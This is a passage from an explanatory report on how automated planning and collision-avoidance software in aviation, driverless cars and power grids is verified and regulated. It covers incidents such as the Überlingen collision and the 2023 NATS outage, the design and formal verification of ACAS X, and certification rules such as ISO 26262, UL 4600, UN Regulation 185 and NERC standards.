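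A planner that uses capacity more fully also leaves less room for error. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told Hurt that better weather information shows flights can operate where the older system would often have ruled them out. This helps when the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, more aircraft will be near the storm and their pilots will all ask to turn away from it at about the same time.

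### Losing a system that controllers depend on

If SMART stopped working today, traffic managers would lose a source of advice but could go back to their existing tools. An outage will be more serious once the new flow system replaces the old one. In November, lawmakers asked what would keep air traffic control running during a SMART outage, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

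On 13 November, three days after the nationwide expansion, the FAA halted all flights in the United States for about four hours, but the timing alone is poor evidence that SMART was responsible. The vendor denied any connection, and AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled SMART out because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) reports that Bedford told Congress a contractor's technician had installed a new router in Arkansas, and the network had become unstable and sent a flood of messages that overloaded old copper lines.

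On 28 August 2023, one unusual input stopped both the main and backup software that processed flight plans at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The software took plans that airlines had filed through EUROCONTROL, extracted the part of each route inside UK airspace and passed it to the controllers' system. It did no planning itself. An independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, chaired by Jeff Halliwell, published its final report in 2024.

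The flight plan that stopped the software was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan was valid, but its route included two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for the exit point. That point was not listed in the version of the route being searched, so the software searched for the next one, Deauville, by its code and matched Devils Lake instead. The flight now seemed to leave the UK before entering it, and the software could not extract a UK section.

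Its designers had made it shut down in such a case to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down too. The sequence took less than 20 seconds. Tesla's paired computers have the same weakness. The NATS software could have set the one plan aside for a person to examine and continued processing the rest.

Controllers had about four hours of flight data stored, but engineers did not fix the problem in that time. Attempts to fix it remotely failed, so the on-call engineer had to travel to the site, and NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. Staff entered flight plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

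Controllers kept aircraft safely apart throughout, partly because those flow restrictions reduced traffic to a level they could manage with hand-entered plans. If an outage had disabled the flow tools as well, managers would have had to work out a safe level of traffic with less information, while aircraft already in the air kept arriving.

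## How planners keep aircraft apart

Away from airports, controllers normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 900 km/h, would close a 5-nautical-mile gap in about 19 seconds. Several layers of software therefore watch for conflicts, and the layers that act later leave people less choice.

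### From a warning to an instruction

Conflict prediction tools project each aircraft's path up to about 20 minutes ahead, using its flight plan, current position and the forecast wind, and mark any pair that would come too close. Many let the controller try out a new height or route before giving it to the pilot. Some also propose a manoeuvre, but it takes effect only if the controller issues it. Flow planners such as SMART work further ahead.

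The short-term conflict alert looks about two minutes ahead. It mostly extends the aircraft's current tracks, because at that range their present movement matters more than their flight plans. It only warns the controller, who has to find a solution.

In the last minute, an on-board system takes over, which on today's airliners is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It works without help from the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, it warns the pilots with a traffic advisory. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

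TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA (Maggard, 2023), describes a head-on collision between an Embraer jet and a Boeing 737 over Brazil in 2006. The Embraer's pilots had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not working, so neither crew got a warning. Everyone on the Boeing died.

### Two contradictory instructions at Überlingen

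On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 freighter and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two positions alone and noticed the conflict late. Maintenance had disabled the visual short-term alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own system but could not reach him by phone.

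Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. After another seven seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet. The collision killed 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

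Either set of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have passed above the Boeing under the TCAS instructions, or below it under the controller's, with the Boeing staying level. But TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction, and the controller didn't know what instructions the crews had received from TCAS.

There had already been a near miss in Japan in January 2001. According to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 followed the controller instead of TCAS, and a last-second manoeuvre saved two aircraft with 677 people on board. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not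 address it. An ICAO spokesman quoted in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* confirmed that no international standard did.

The German investigators concluded that the only sensible procedure was for the crew to follow a resolution advisory at once and then tell the controller, because checking with the controller first could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. ICAO has since adopted this rule. Pilots must follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and once they report it, the controller must not try to change their path until the conflict is over.

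Crews can still break the priority rule under stress. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS uses hand-written rules to choose its advisories. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that this logic is hard for engineers to modify or adapt to new sources of position data. Since 2008, the FAA has been developing a successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which uses a policy computed in advance and stored as a table.

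The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model as in Nau's flat-tyre example. It has states, actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) for each next state and a cost for each action or outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, so in ACAS X it includes the previous advisory.

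Dynamic programming then solves the problem backwards from the moment the aircraft pass each other. Let V₀(s) be the cost of a collision if they are too close at that moment, and 0 otherwise. With k steps left, the cost of advisory a in state s is

Qₖ(s,a) = c(a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) Vₖ₋₁(s′), with Vₖ(s) = minₐ Qₖ(s,a),

where c(a) is the cost of disturbing the pilot with that advisory.

In a small example, each step lasts ten seconds, and the aircraft collide if they are at the same height at the end. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision, 10 for each step with an advisory to climb and zero for waiting. If the system waits, the relative height has a 50% chance of staying the same, a 25% chance of increasing by 250 feet and a 25% chance of decreasing by 250 feet. If the system tells the higher aircraft to climb, there is a 90% chance that the gap grows by 250 feet and a 10% chance that the pilot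 is too slow and the gap stays the same.

| Time left | Height difference | Cost of waiting | Cost of "climb" | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0 ft | 500 | 110 | Climb |
| 10 s | 250 ft | 250 | 10 | Climb |
| 10 s | 500 ft | 0 | 10 | Wait |
| 20 s | 0 ft | 60 | 30 | Climb |
| 20 s | 250 ft | 32.5 | 11 | Climb |
| 20 s | 500 ft | 2.5 | 10 | Wait |

The program fills in the 10-second rows first and uses their lowest costs to calculate the 20-second rows. At 20 seconds and 250 feet, waiting has an expected cost of 0.25 × 110 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 32.5. At 500 feet, waiting has the lower expected cost because there is only a 25% chance that the gap will shrink, and an advisory ten seconds later can still correct that. Waiting in such cases lets ACAS X avoid some unnecessary alerts.

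Designers choose the costs, as they choose the weights in a car's planner. If an advisory cost 80 instead of 10, the system would wait at 20 seconds and 250 feet, because waiting would cost 85 and issuing the advisory would cost 88.

The real table covers seven quantities: the height difference, both vertical speeds, the horizontal distance, the relative speed, its direction and the previous advisory. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists 16 advisories, from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to "strengthen descent to at least 2,500". The system also has a message for encounters with several aircraft, and "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not act. It stores values instead of costs, so it chooses the advisory with the highest one, but the principle is the same. In flight, it interpolates between the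 nearest entries in the table and makes corrections, for example if the ground is close.

The probabilities include assumptions about how pilots respond to alerts. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that an earlier version assumed the same response to every alert, which can reduce safety when real pilots respond differently. They therefore extended the method to account for uncertain responses.

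### Where the variants stand

| Variant | Intended use | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | Published 2018, revised 2023 | Allowed in the US and the EU, but not yet widespread |
| Xo | Special procedures, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways | Part of the Xa standard | Covered by the FAA's equipment standard |
| Xu | Larger drones | Published 2020 | In development in 2023, according to Maggard |
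| sXu | Small drones | Published 2022 | In development in 2023, according to Maggard |
| Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | Draft | Prototype |

The FAA's equipment standard for Xa took effect in February 2020, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for approval under it, according to Maggard. The EU has allowed Xa as an alternative to TCAS since 10 March 2025 (FlightGlobal, *European legislation clears aircraft to fly with ACAS Xa collision-avoidance systems*). EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, notes that no other ACAS X variant has been shown to match TCAS in European airspace. A bill in the US Congress would require the FAA to plan for widespread adoption of ACAS X.

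For drones, an FAA radar standard in force since February 2026 includes a class designed to support Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace. EUROCAE, the European standards body, released the draft standard for Xr for comment in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026).

Xr attracted attention after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked, but it does not give manoeuvre instructions so close to the ground. The FAA's Neal Suchy told investigators that Xa, with its current limits, would not have given any either. In a simulation, a prototype of Xr on the helicopter warned its crew 73 seconds before the collision. That would have left time to react, but the warning only alerted the crew to traffic and did not instruct them to manoeuvre.

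In November 2026, US lawmakers agreed in principle to require equipment that shows pilots the broadcast positions of nearby aircraft. The Senate's version sets a deadline of the end of 2031, but Congress still has to pass the law. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (2026) reports that, according to the investigators' modelling, such a system could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds ahead.

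### Proving when an advisory is safe

No system can prevent every collision, since two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore asked under what conditions an advisory is safe if the pilot follows it. They worked with the ACAS X developers and received FAA funding. They define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

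Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will come within 500 feet of each other horizontally in ten seconds. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, she accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until she reaches that rate. After that, the aircraft has gained at least 25t − 39 feet, where t is the number of seconds since she reacted. If she reacts at once, it gains at least 211 feet in the ten seconds, and the advisory is safe. If she flies level for five seconds first, it may gain only 86 feet, which counts as a near collision.

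The researchers turned this reasoning into a formula for each advisory's safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following it can't lead to a near collision. They then described the encounter as a program that combines the equations of flight with the system's choices, and proved a statement of this form in KeYmaera, a theorem prover:

(safe start) → [(choose a safe advisory or keep the old one; fly)*] (no near collision),

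where the star means any number of repetitions. With this proof, they could check an entry in the table by putting its numbers into the formula, without simulating every possible future.

They compared the formula with a 2015 version of the table at 648,591,384,375 points. Assuming that pilots react after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), which are points where the table's choice fails the test but another available advisory passes it. The remaining 97.7% also includes points where no advisory passes, so it isn't a success rate.

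The 2016 study covered only the roughly 196 billion points with no earlier advisory in force. It again found about 15 billion counterexamples, close to 8% of those points. Neither percentage is a probability of collision, because many points in the table represent situations that aircraft rarely encounter.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet higher, which is descending at the same rate. They will pass each other in 22 seconds. If both carried on, they would cross in height well before that and pass about 1,000 feet apart. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off 155 feet above its starting height, the intruder descends to 89 feet above that starting height, and they pass 66 feet apart. The developers traced much of the fault to poor estimates of when the two aircraft would meet, and began to correct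 them.

Many of the other counterexamples were less serious, because ACAS X can change its advisory every second and the test assumed that pilots would follow the first one forever. The 2016 study added a more lenient test, which an advisory passes if a later one can still prevent the collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples (at most 0.14% of all points), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The researchers gave these cases to the developers for further tests.

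The proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who responds within five seconds, or three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. The assumption about pilots may be optimistic. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly, but the article promotes extra cockpit equipment. The comparison also covered only the points stored in the table, not the values interpolated between them, and left out the corrections made in flight. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table but not a verification.

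Later work relaxed some of these limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices and may get in the way. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives safe regions automatically, whereas the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work.

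### Replacing the table with neural networks

The table for an early prototype of Xu, the drone variant, was too large for typical aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, which cut the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. Each network has 300 units that output max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The networks can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or give no advisory.

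In 2017, Katz and colleagues built a program called Reluplex to check these networks. The user specifies a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and Reluplex searches the range for an input that produces that output. Each unit outputs either zero or its sum unchanged, so the network is a set of linear equations with a two-way choice at every unit. Reluplex splits the problem on these choices only when necessary, much as branch and bound does. If it finds no such input, the network does not produce the forbidden output anywhere in the range, which testing cannot establish.

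One property was that the network must command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved that the networks this property applied to satisfied it, and found inputs for which networks violated some of the other properties. Its successors are faster, and the networks have become a standard benchmark for verification tools.

These proofs concern a single output, but a collision depends on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could run the network on every possible input. They then worked backwards from every type of near collision, one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have given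 the command that led to the next state. If such a chain reached back to aircraft more than 10 nautical miles apart, the rounded system was unsafe. They replayed the chain on the original networks to see whether these failed too.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a real failure, although the analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the drone was moving away from the intruder's path and the network turned it back. In another, the network switched from a left turn to a hard right turn seconds before the collision. The likely cause was that the angle to the intruder had jumped from −180° to 180°, which is the same direction but a very different number.

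Random testing would have missed many of these failures. When one aircraft was also changing height relative to the other, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 near collisions. Bak and Tran proved the system safe, but only with rounded inputs and for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least 590 knots). That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof excludes most of the conditions in which drones would fly. The failures occurred in networks based on an early prototype, so they don't show that the standardised Xu is unsafe.

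### Automating the controller's job

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing programs that do the controller's job. They monitor traffic in simulated UK airspace and issue instructions to the aircraft. The researchers have built five, using hand-written rules, search, optimisation or reinforcement learning.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a test for AI agents adapted from the basic course that NATS gives to new trainees. This is a better test than the simplified problems in most academic work, because it follows the regulator's requirements and the assessment resembles a trainee's first simulator exam. Each agent completes three 30-minute runs, and a separate assessor reviews the results.

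In January 2025, the rules-based program was rated "Unsatisfactory" in all four competencies. In August it was rated "Satisfactory" in three, which *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes as close to a passing grade. The program had improved quickly but still had not passed an exam that human trainees take long before they handle real traffic. The runs were also too short to rule out rare errors. A program that let aircraft get too close once every 100 hours would have about a 98% chance of completing 90 minutes without doing so.

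Most automation work in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, has kept a human controller in charge and tested software as an adviser. This raises the separate question of whether controllers accept the software's advice.

Bluebird's next aim is a live shadow trial, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026). The program would receive real traffic data and propose instructions, but pilots would hear only the human controller. This would test the program on real traffic instead of exam scenarios, at no risk to passengers. However, once its instructions differed from the controller's, researchers would need the simulation again to see where its plan would have led, because the real aircraft would be following the controller's instructions.

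## What evidence of safety the rules require in each sector

Regulators in the three sectors check different things. In Europe, a government authority must approve a car's driving system before the manufacturer can sell it. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and federal regulators step in when something goes wrong. Aviation authorities examine how engineers specified, wrote and tested a program. Grid regulators leave the choice of software to the operator and check how the operator runs the grid.

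### Faults, and hazards without a fault

Carmakers use two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, where a part breaks or a program fails to meet its specification. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, for example because a camera's range is too short or the specification left out a situation.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the severity of the harm a fault could cause (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, called exposure (up to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). The standard combines the ratings in a table that in effect adds them up. A total of 7 puts the hazard in class A, 8 in B, 9 in C and 10 in D, which demands the strictest development process. For example, a fault that could make a car swerve into oncoming traffic might have a severity of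 3 and an exposure of 4. If most drivers could steer back in time, the third rating is 2 and the hazard is in class C. In a driverless car nobody can steer back, so the third rating rises to 3 and the hazard moves to class D.

Most of the bad decisions behind the recalls and crashes described earlier fall under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Waymo's cars drove past school buses although no part had broken, and Uber's software delayed emergency braking because engineers had programmed it to. Engineers who follow the standard sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign the car to deal with the known hazards and search for unknown ones in simulation and on the road. Nobody can count the situations that are still unknown, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

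### What goes into a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, covers how to make that argument. The developer writes a safety case, which breaks the claim that the car is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. For school buses, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim.** The car stays stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out.
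- **Argument.** The car detects the stop arm, and no other goal in the planner outranks the duty to stay stopped.
- **Evidence.** Detection rates on recorded buses, simulated encounters (including some in which the car seems to be blocking the bus), and violations per encounter on the road.

UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment and measurements that would reveal a false claim once the car is in use. It sets no pass mark for how well the car drives. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but a developer trying to show that a car is safe may not look hard for reasons why it isn't. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people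 writing it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

### Approval before sale in Europe and under the UN rules

The UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts worldwide negotiations on vehicle rules, adopted the first global framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Its two texts share technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, where an authority examines a type of vehicle before sale and other participating countries accept the result. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists cars, buses, vans and lorries among the vehicles covered. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also be used by countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains, but each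 country must first write it into its own law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, starting a six-month period for objections. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of participating countries object. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, gives January 2027 as the expected date in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

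UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. To show this, manufacturers test it in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, write a safety case, have their safety management audited and monitor the cars after sale. According to session minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail test methods.

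This choice is reasonable because a developer can tune a planner to pass a fixed set of tests, and passing them would be little evidence of how it drives in other situations. But two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, and under mutual recognition a manufacturer needs approval from only one of them. Guidance on how to interpret the requirements was still a draft in the spring of 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as proof that the technology works.

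The EU already has its own rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which lets national authorities approve fully automated vehicles for uses such as passenger services in a defined area, trips between hubs and automated parking. As adopted, it allowed only small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year. The manufacturer submits documents on the system's design and safety management, and the authority audits them and carries out its own tests. The regulation's suggested target is no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, which no test programme before launch could confirm by driving alone. EU law can adopt UN vehicle regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission, 2025), so UN Regulation 185 could offer manufacturers a second route to approval.

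Type approval also applies to later changes. A separate UN regulation, No. 156, requires the manufacturer to track which software version each approval covers and to assess every update before sending it out. If an update affects something the authority approved, the manufacturer needs the authority's consent. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does, and can be wrong. Waymo's August 2025 release affected how its cars treated school buses, which its engineers presumably did not expect.

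Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government authorises each type of vehicle and names a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The government can later change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and managers who hide safety information can be prosecuted. It plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

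### Self-certification in the United States, and permits in California

No US federal agency approves a self-driving car's planner before the car goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover brakes, lights and airbags but not driving decisions. NHTSA collects crash reports and can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. This system lets companies correct software quickly, but the evidence comes from public roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN's global text uses a safety case instead of a single numerical pass mark. Under the treaty behind that text, a country that votes for the text must consider it in its own rule-making but does not have to adopt it.

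States can add their own permits. California approved new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and then at least 50,000 without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles in each phase. This testing can reveal common problems, but it covers far too few miles to measure the rate of rare crashes.

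The application must also describe a safety case. The text of the rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists five subjects for it: functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. ISO 26262 covers the first and ISO 21448 the second. The department can consult outside experts, and it approves the application only if the company's evidence satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

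A company has to apply again, and drive another 25,000 test miles (250,000 for heavy trucks), before it makes any of these changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- fewer restrictions, for example on weather
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

A new version of the driving software is not on the list of changes that need approval, so a release like Waymo's of August 2025 would not need it, even though that release changed how the cars behaved on every street they already used.

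The company must certify that its cars are designed to obey traffic law except where breaking it makes people safer. The rules do not specify how much safer the illegal option has to be, so the company decides this when it sets how the planner weighs breaking the law against safety. Waymo said its cars may have entered closed freeway lanes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a trade-off of this kind.

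Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This rule would not have required cars to store any data from the closed-lane incidents, because none involved a collision. It also does not mention the planner's predictions or the planner's scores for other options.

California has more power once the cars are in use. The department can limit the size of a fleet, its hours or the roads it uses, and it can immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system.

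### How aviation authorities approve software

Developers of ground-based air traffic software follow a joint standard, called ED-109A in Europe and DO-278A in the United States. It has six assurance levels, from AL1, the strictest, to AL6. The level required depends on how much harm the software could contribute to.

The central idea is traceability. Engineers break each system requirement into detailed software requirements and link every piece of code to the requirement it serves. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code these tests run. At AL3, the tests must run every statement. At AL2, they must also try both outcomes of every decision, and at AL1 they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. If the tests never reach some code, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

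EU Regulation 2023/1768 determines who approves the finished equipment. EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots or to keep aircraft apart. For equipment such as radars and navigation aids, an approved design organisation declares that its design complies. Most other systems, including flow-management tools, need only a statement of compliance, which the air traffic service provider can issue itself. So a program that proposes manoeuvres to a controller would need an EASA certificate, but a European equivalent of SMART would not.

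Under an earlier regulation, 2017/373, European providers must also assess the safety of each change to their systems, including software updates, and notify the authority that oversees them. The authority chooses which changes to review, and the provider can't put those into service until the authority approves them. In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control and buys the software, and a separate office within the FAA oversees the safety of both. The lawmakers who wanted an outside check on SMART therefore asked Congress's auditors for one.

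For equipment on board aircraft, developers and manufacturers supply different evidence. The published standard for ACAS Xa, a collision avoidance system, includes the table of values that determines its advisories. Its developers tested whether those advisories were wise by using the table in large numbers of simulated encounters. A manufacturer then has to show that its own unit calculates the same advisories correctly. This keeps every aircraft that uses the system on the same policy, but correcting a bad entry in the table means revising the standard.

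### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Existing aviation standards do not fit software that learns from data. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers can't rely on the existing standards for such systems, in the air or on the ground.

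The committee has since drafted ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for developing and certifying products that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment on 1 August 2025. That month, SAE International's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but no final version appears to have been announced. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a target date of June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning, the method behind some of Project Bluebird's controller programs, so ARP6983 would leave gaps for learned planners even once published.

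EASA published proposals on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, but they are not yet binding. They build on the agency's earlier guidance, which divides AI into systems that assist people, systems that work in a team with them, and systems that act largely alone. EASA has so far concentrated on the first two groups.

### Grid rules bind the operator

NERC, a non-profit organisation, writes North America's grid reliability standards, which become mandatory once the federal energy regulator approves them. It requires the people who run control rooms to pass a certification exam, but it does not certify the algorithms they use. Its main operating standard, *Transmission Operations*, requires each transmission operator to make sure somebody assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. As evidence, the operator can show dated computer logs or checklists.

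The assessment covers current conditions and what would happen if a component were lost. It usually draws on the state estimator and the contingency program. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, and its *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) stresses that a person has to make the assessment and that the duty continues when the software fails. MISO's tools were down for almost four hours before the 2003 blackout. Under today's rule, an operator in that position would have to make at least seven assessments by other means.

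Thirty minutes between assessments is still a long time in a crisis. NERC's rules do not apply in Spain, but the events of the Iberian blackout, from the first oscillation at 12:03 to the collapse at 12:33, could almost have fitted between two such assessments.

Another NERC standard covers the quality of the analysis. NERC's *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019) explains that each operator writes its own criteria, which can differ from its neighbour's. Its example criteria include the number of simulated losses the program failed to solve, the time since its last solution, and voltages that look abnormal. These would catch a program that has stalled or received bad data, but are less likely to catch one that finishes normally with a wrong model of how power plants control voltage. The operator doesn't have to show these warnings to the people running the grid, because support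 staff may monitor them instead.

When the software changes, NERC's cybersecurity standards require the operator to check that its security controls still work, but leave it to the operator to test whether the new version produces better or worse schedules. ReliabilityFirst's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), a presentation on a joint study by federal and NERC staff, lists model management and major system upgrades among the areas where the staff identified good practice, but operators are not required to follow it. The federal regulator approves the written market rules that the software must follow when it commits and dispatches plants. European law likewise requires grid operators to run contingency analysis and maintain N-1 security, but does not certify their programs.

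In July 2026, NERC was revising its standards to take better account of solar plants, wind farms, batteries and small generators on local networks, according to the *Reliability Compliance Update* (2026) from PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The revisions change what an operator must study, but not which software it may use. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a question from the Department of Energy, discusses AI mainly as a way to make the grid more reliable.

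This approach makes sense while engineers choose the schedule and can override the program. It would be harder to defend for a learned controller that acts alone, because an operator can't take responsibility for a decision it has no time to review.

### Where the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity (Annex III). The developer of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. For this category, the developer checks its own compliance, and must check again after a substantial modification unless the change was planned and documented at the first assessment.

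These duties may not apply to many grid planning programs. The Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function, which hardly fits a unit-commitment program. European Commission guidance also excludes some established optimisation methods from the definition of AI. The duties are more likely to apply to a neural network that monitors the grid for overloads and switches lines to relieve them.

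These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Cars and aircraft will remain largely exempt after those dates. Vehicle and aviation rules cover them instead, and the Act only requires the EU to take its high-risk requirements into account when it next writes those rules.

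### Why a planner is hard to trace to its requirements

A traceability standard works best when a program's behaviour is written in its code. A planner's behaviour also depends on its planning model, weights and data. In the example of the parked van, an engineer could link the requirement to avoid crossing the centre line with a term in the cost function, the code that calculates it and a test. But whether the car waits or passes still depends on whether that term's weight is 3 or 1, and the code and links are the same for both weights.

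ED-109A covers numbers stored outside the code, such as the boundaries of a sector. Engineers can specify and check each of these numbers and, with more effort, do the same for a dozen hand-set weights. But each of the 45 neural networks that imitated the early ACAS Xu table has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can state the right value for any of them. The code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a developer could reach full coverage by running every statement with a single test, and still learn almost nothing about the advice the network gives. The collisions that Bak and Tran found in simulations of these networks came from what the networks had learned.

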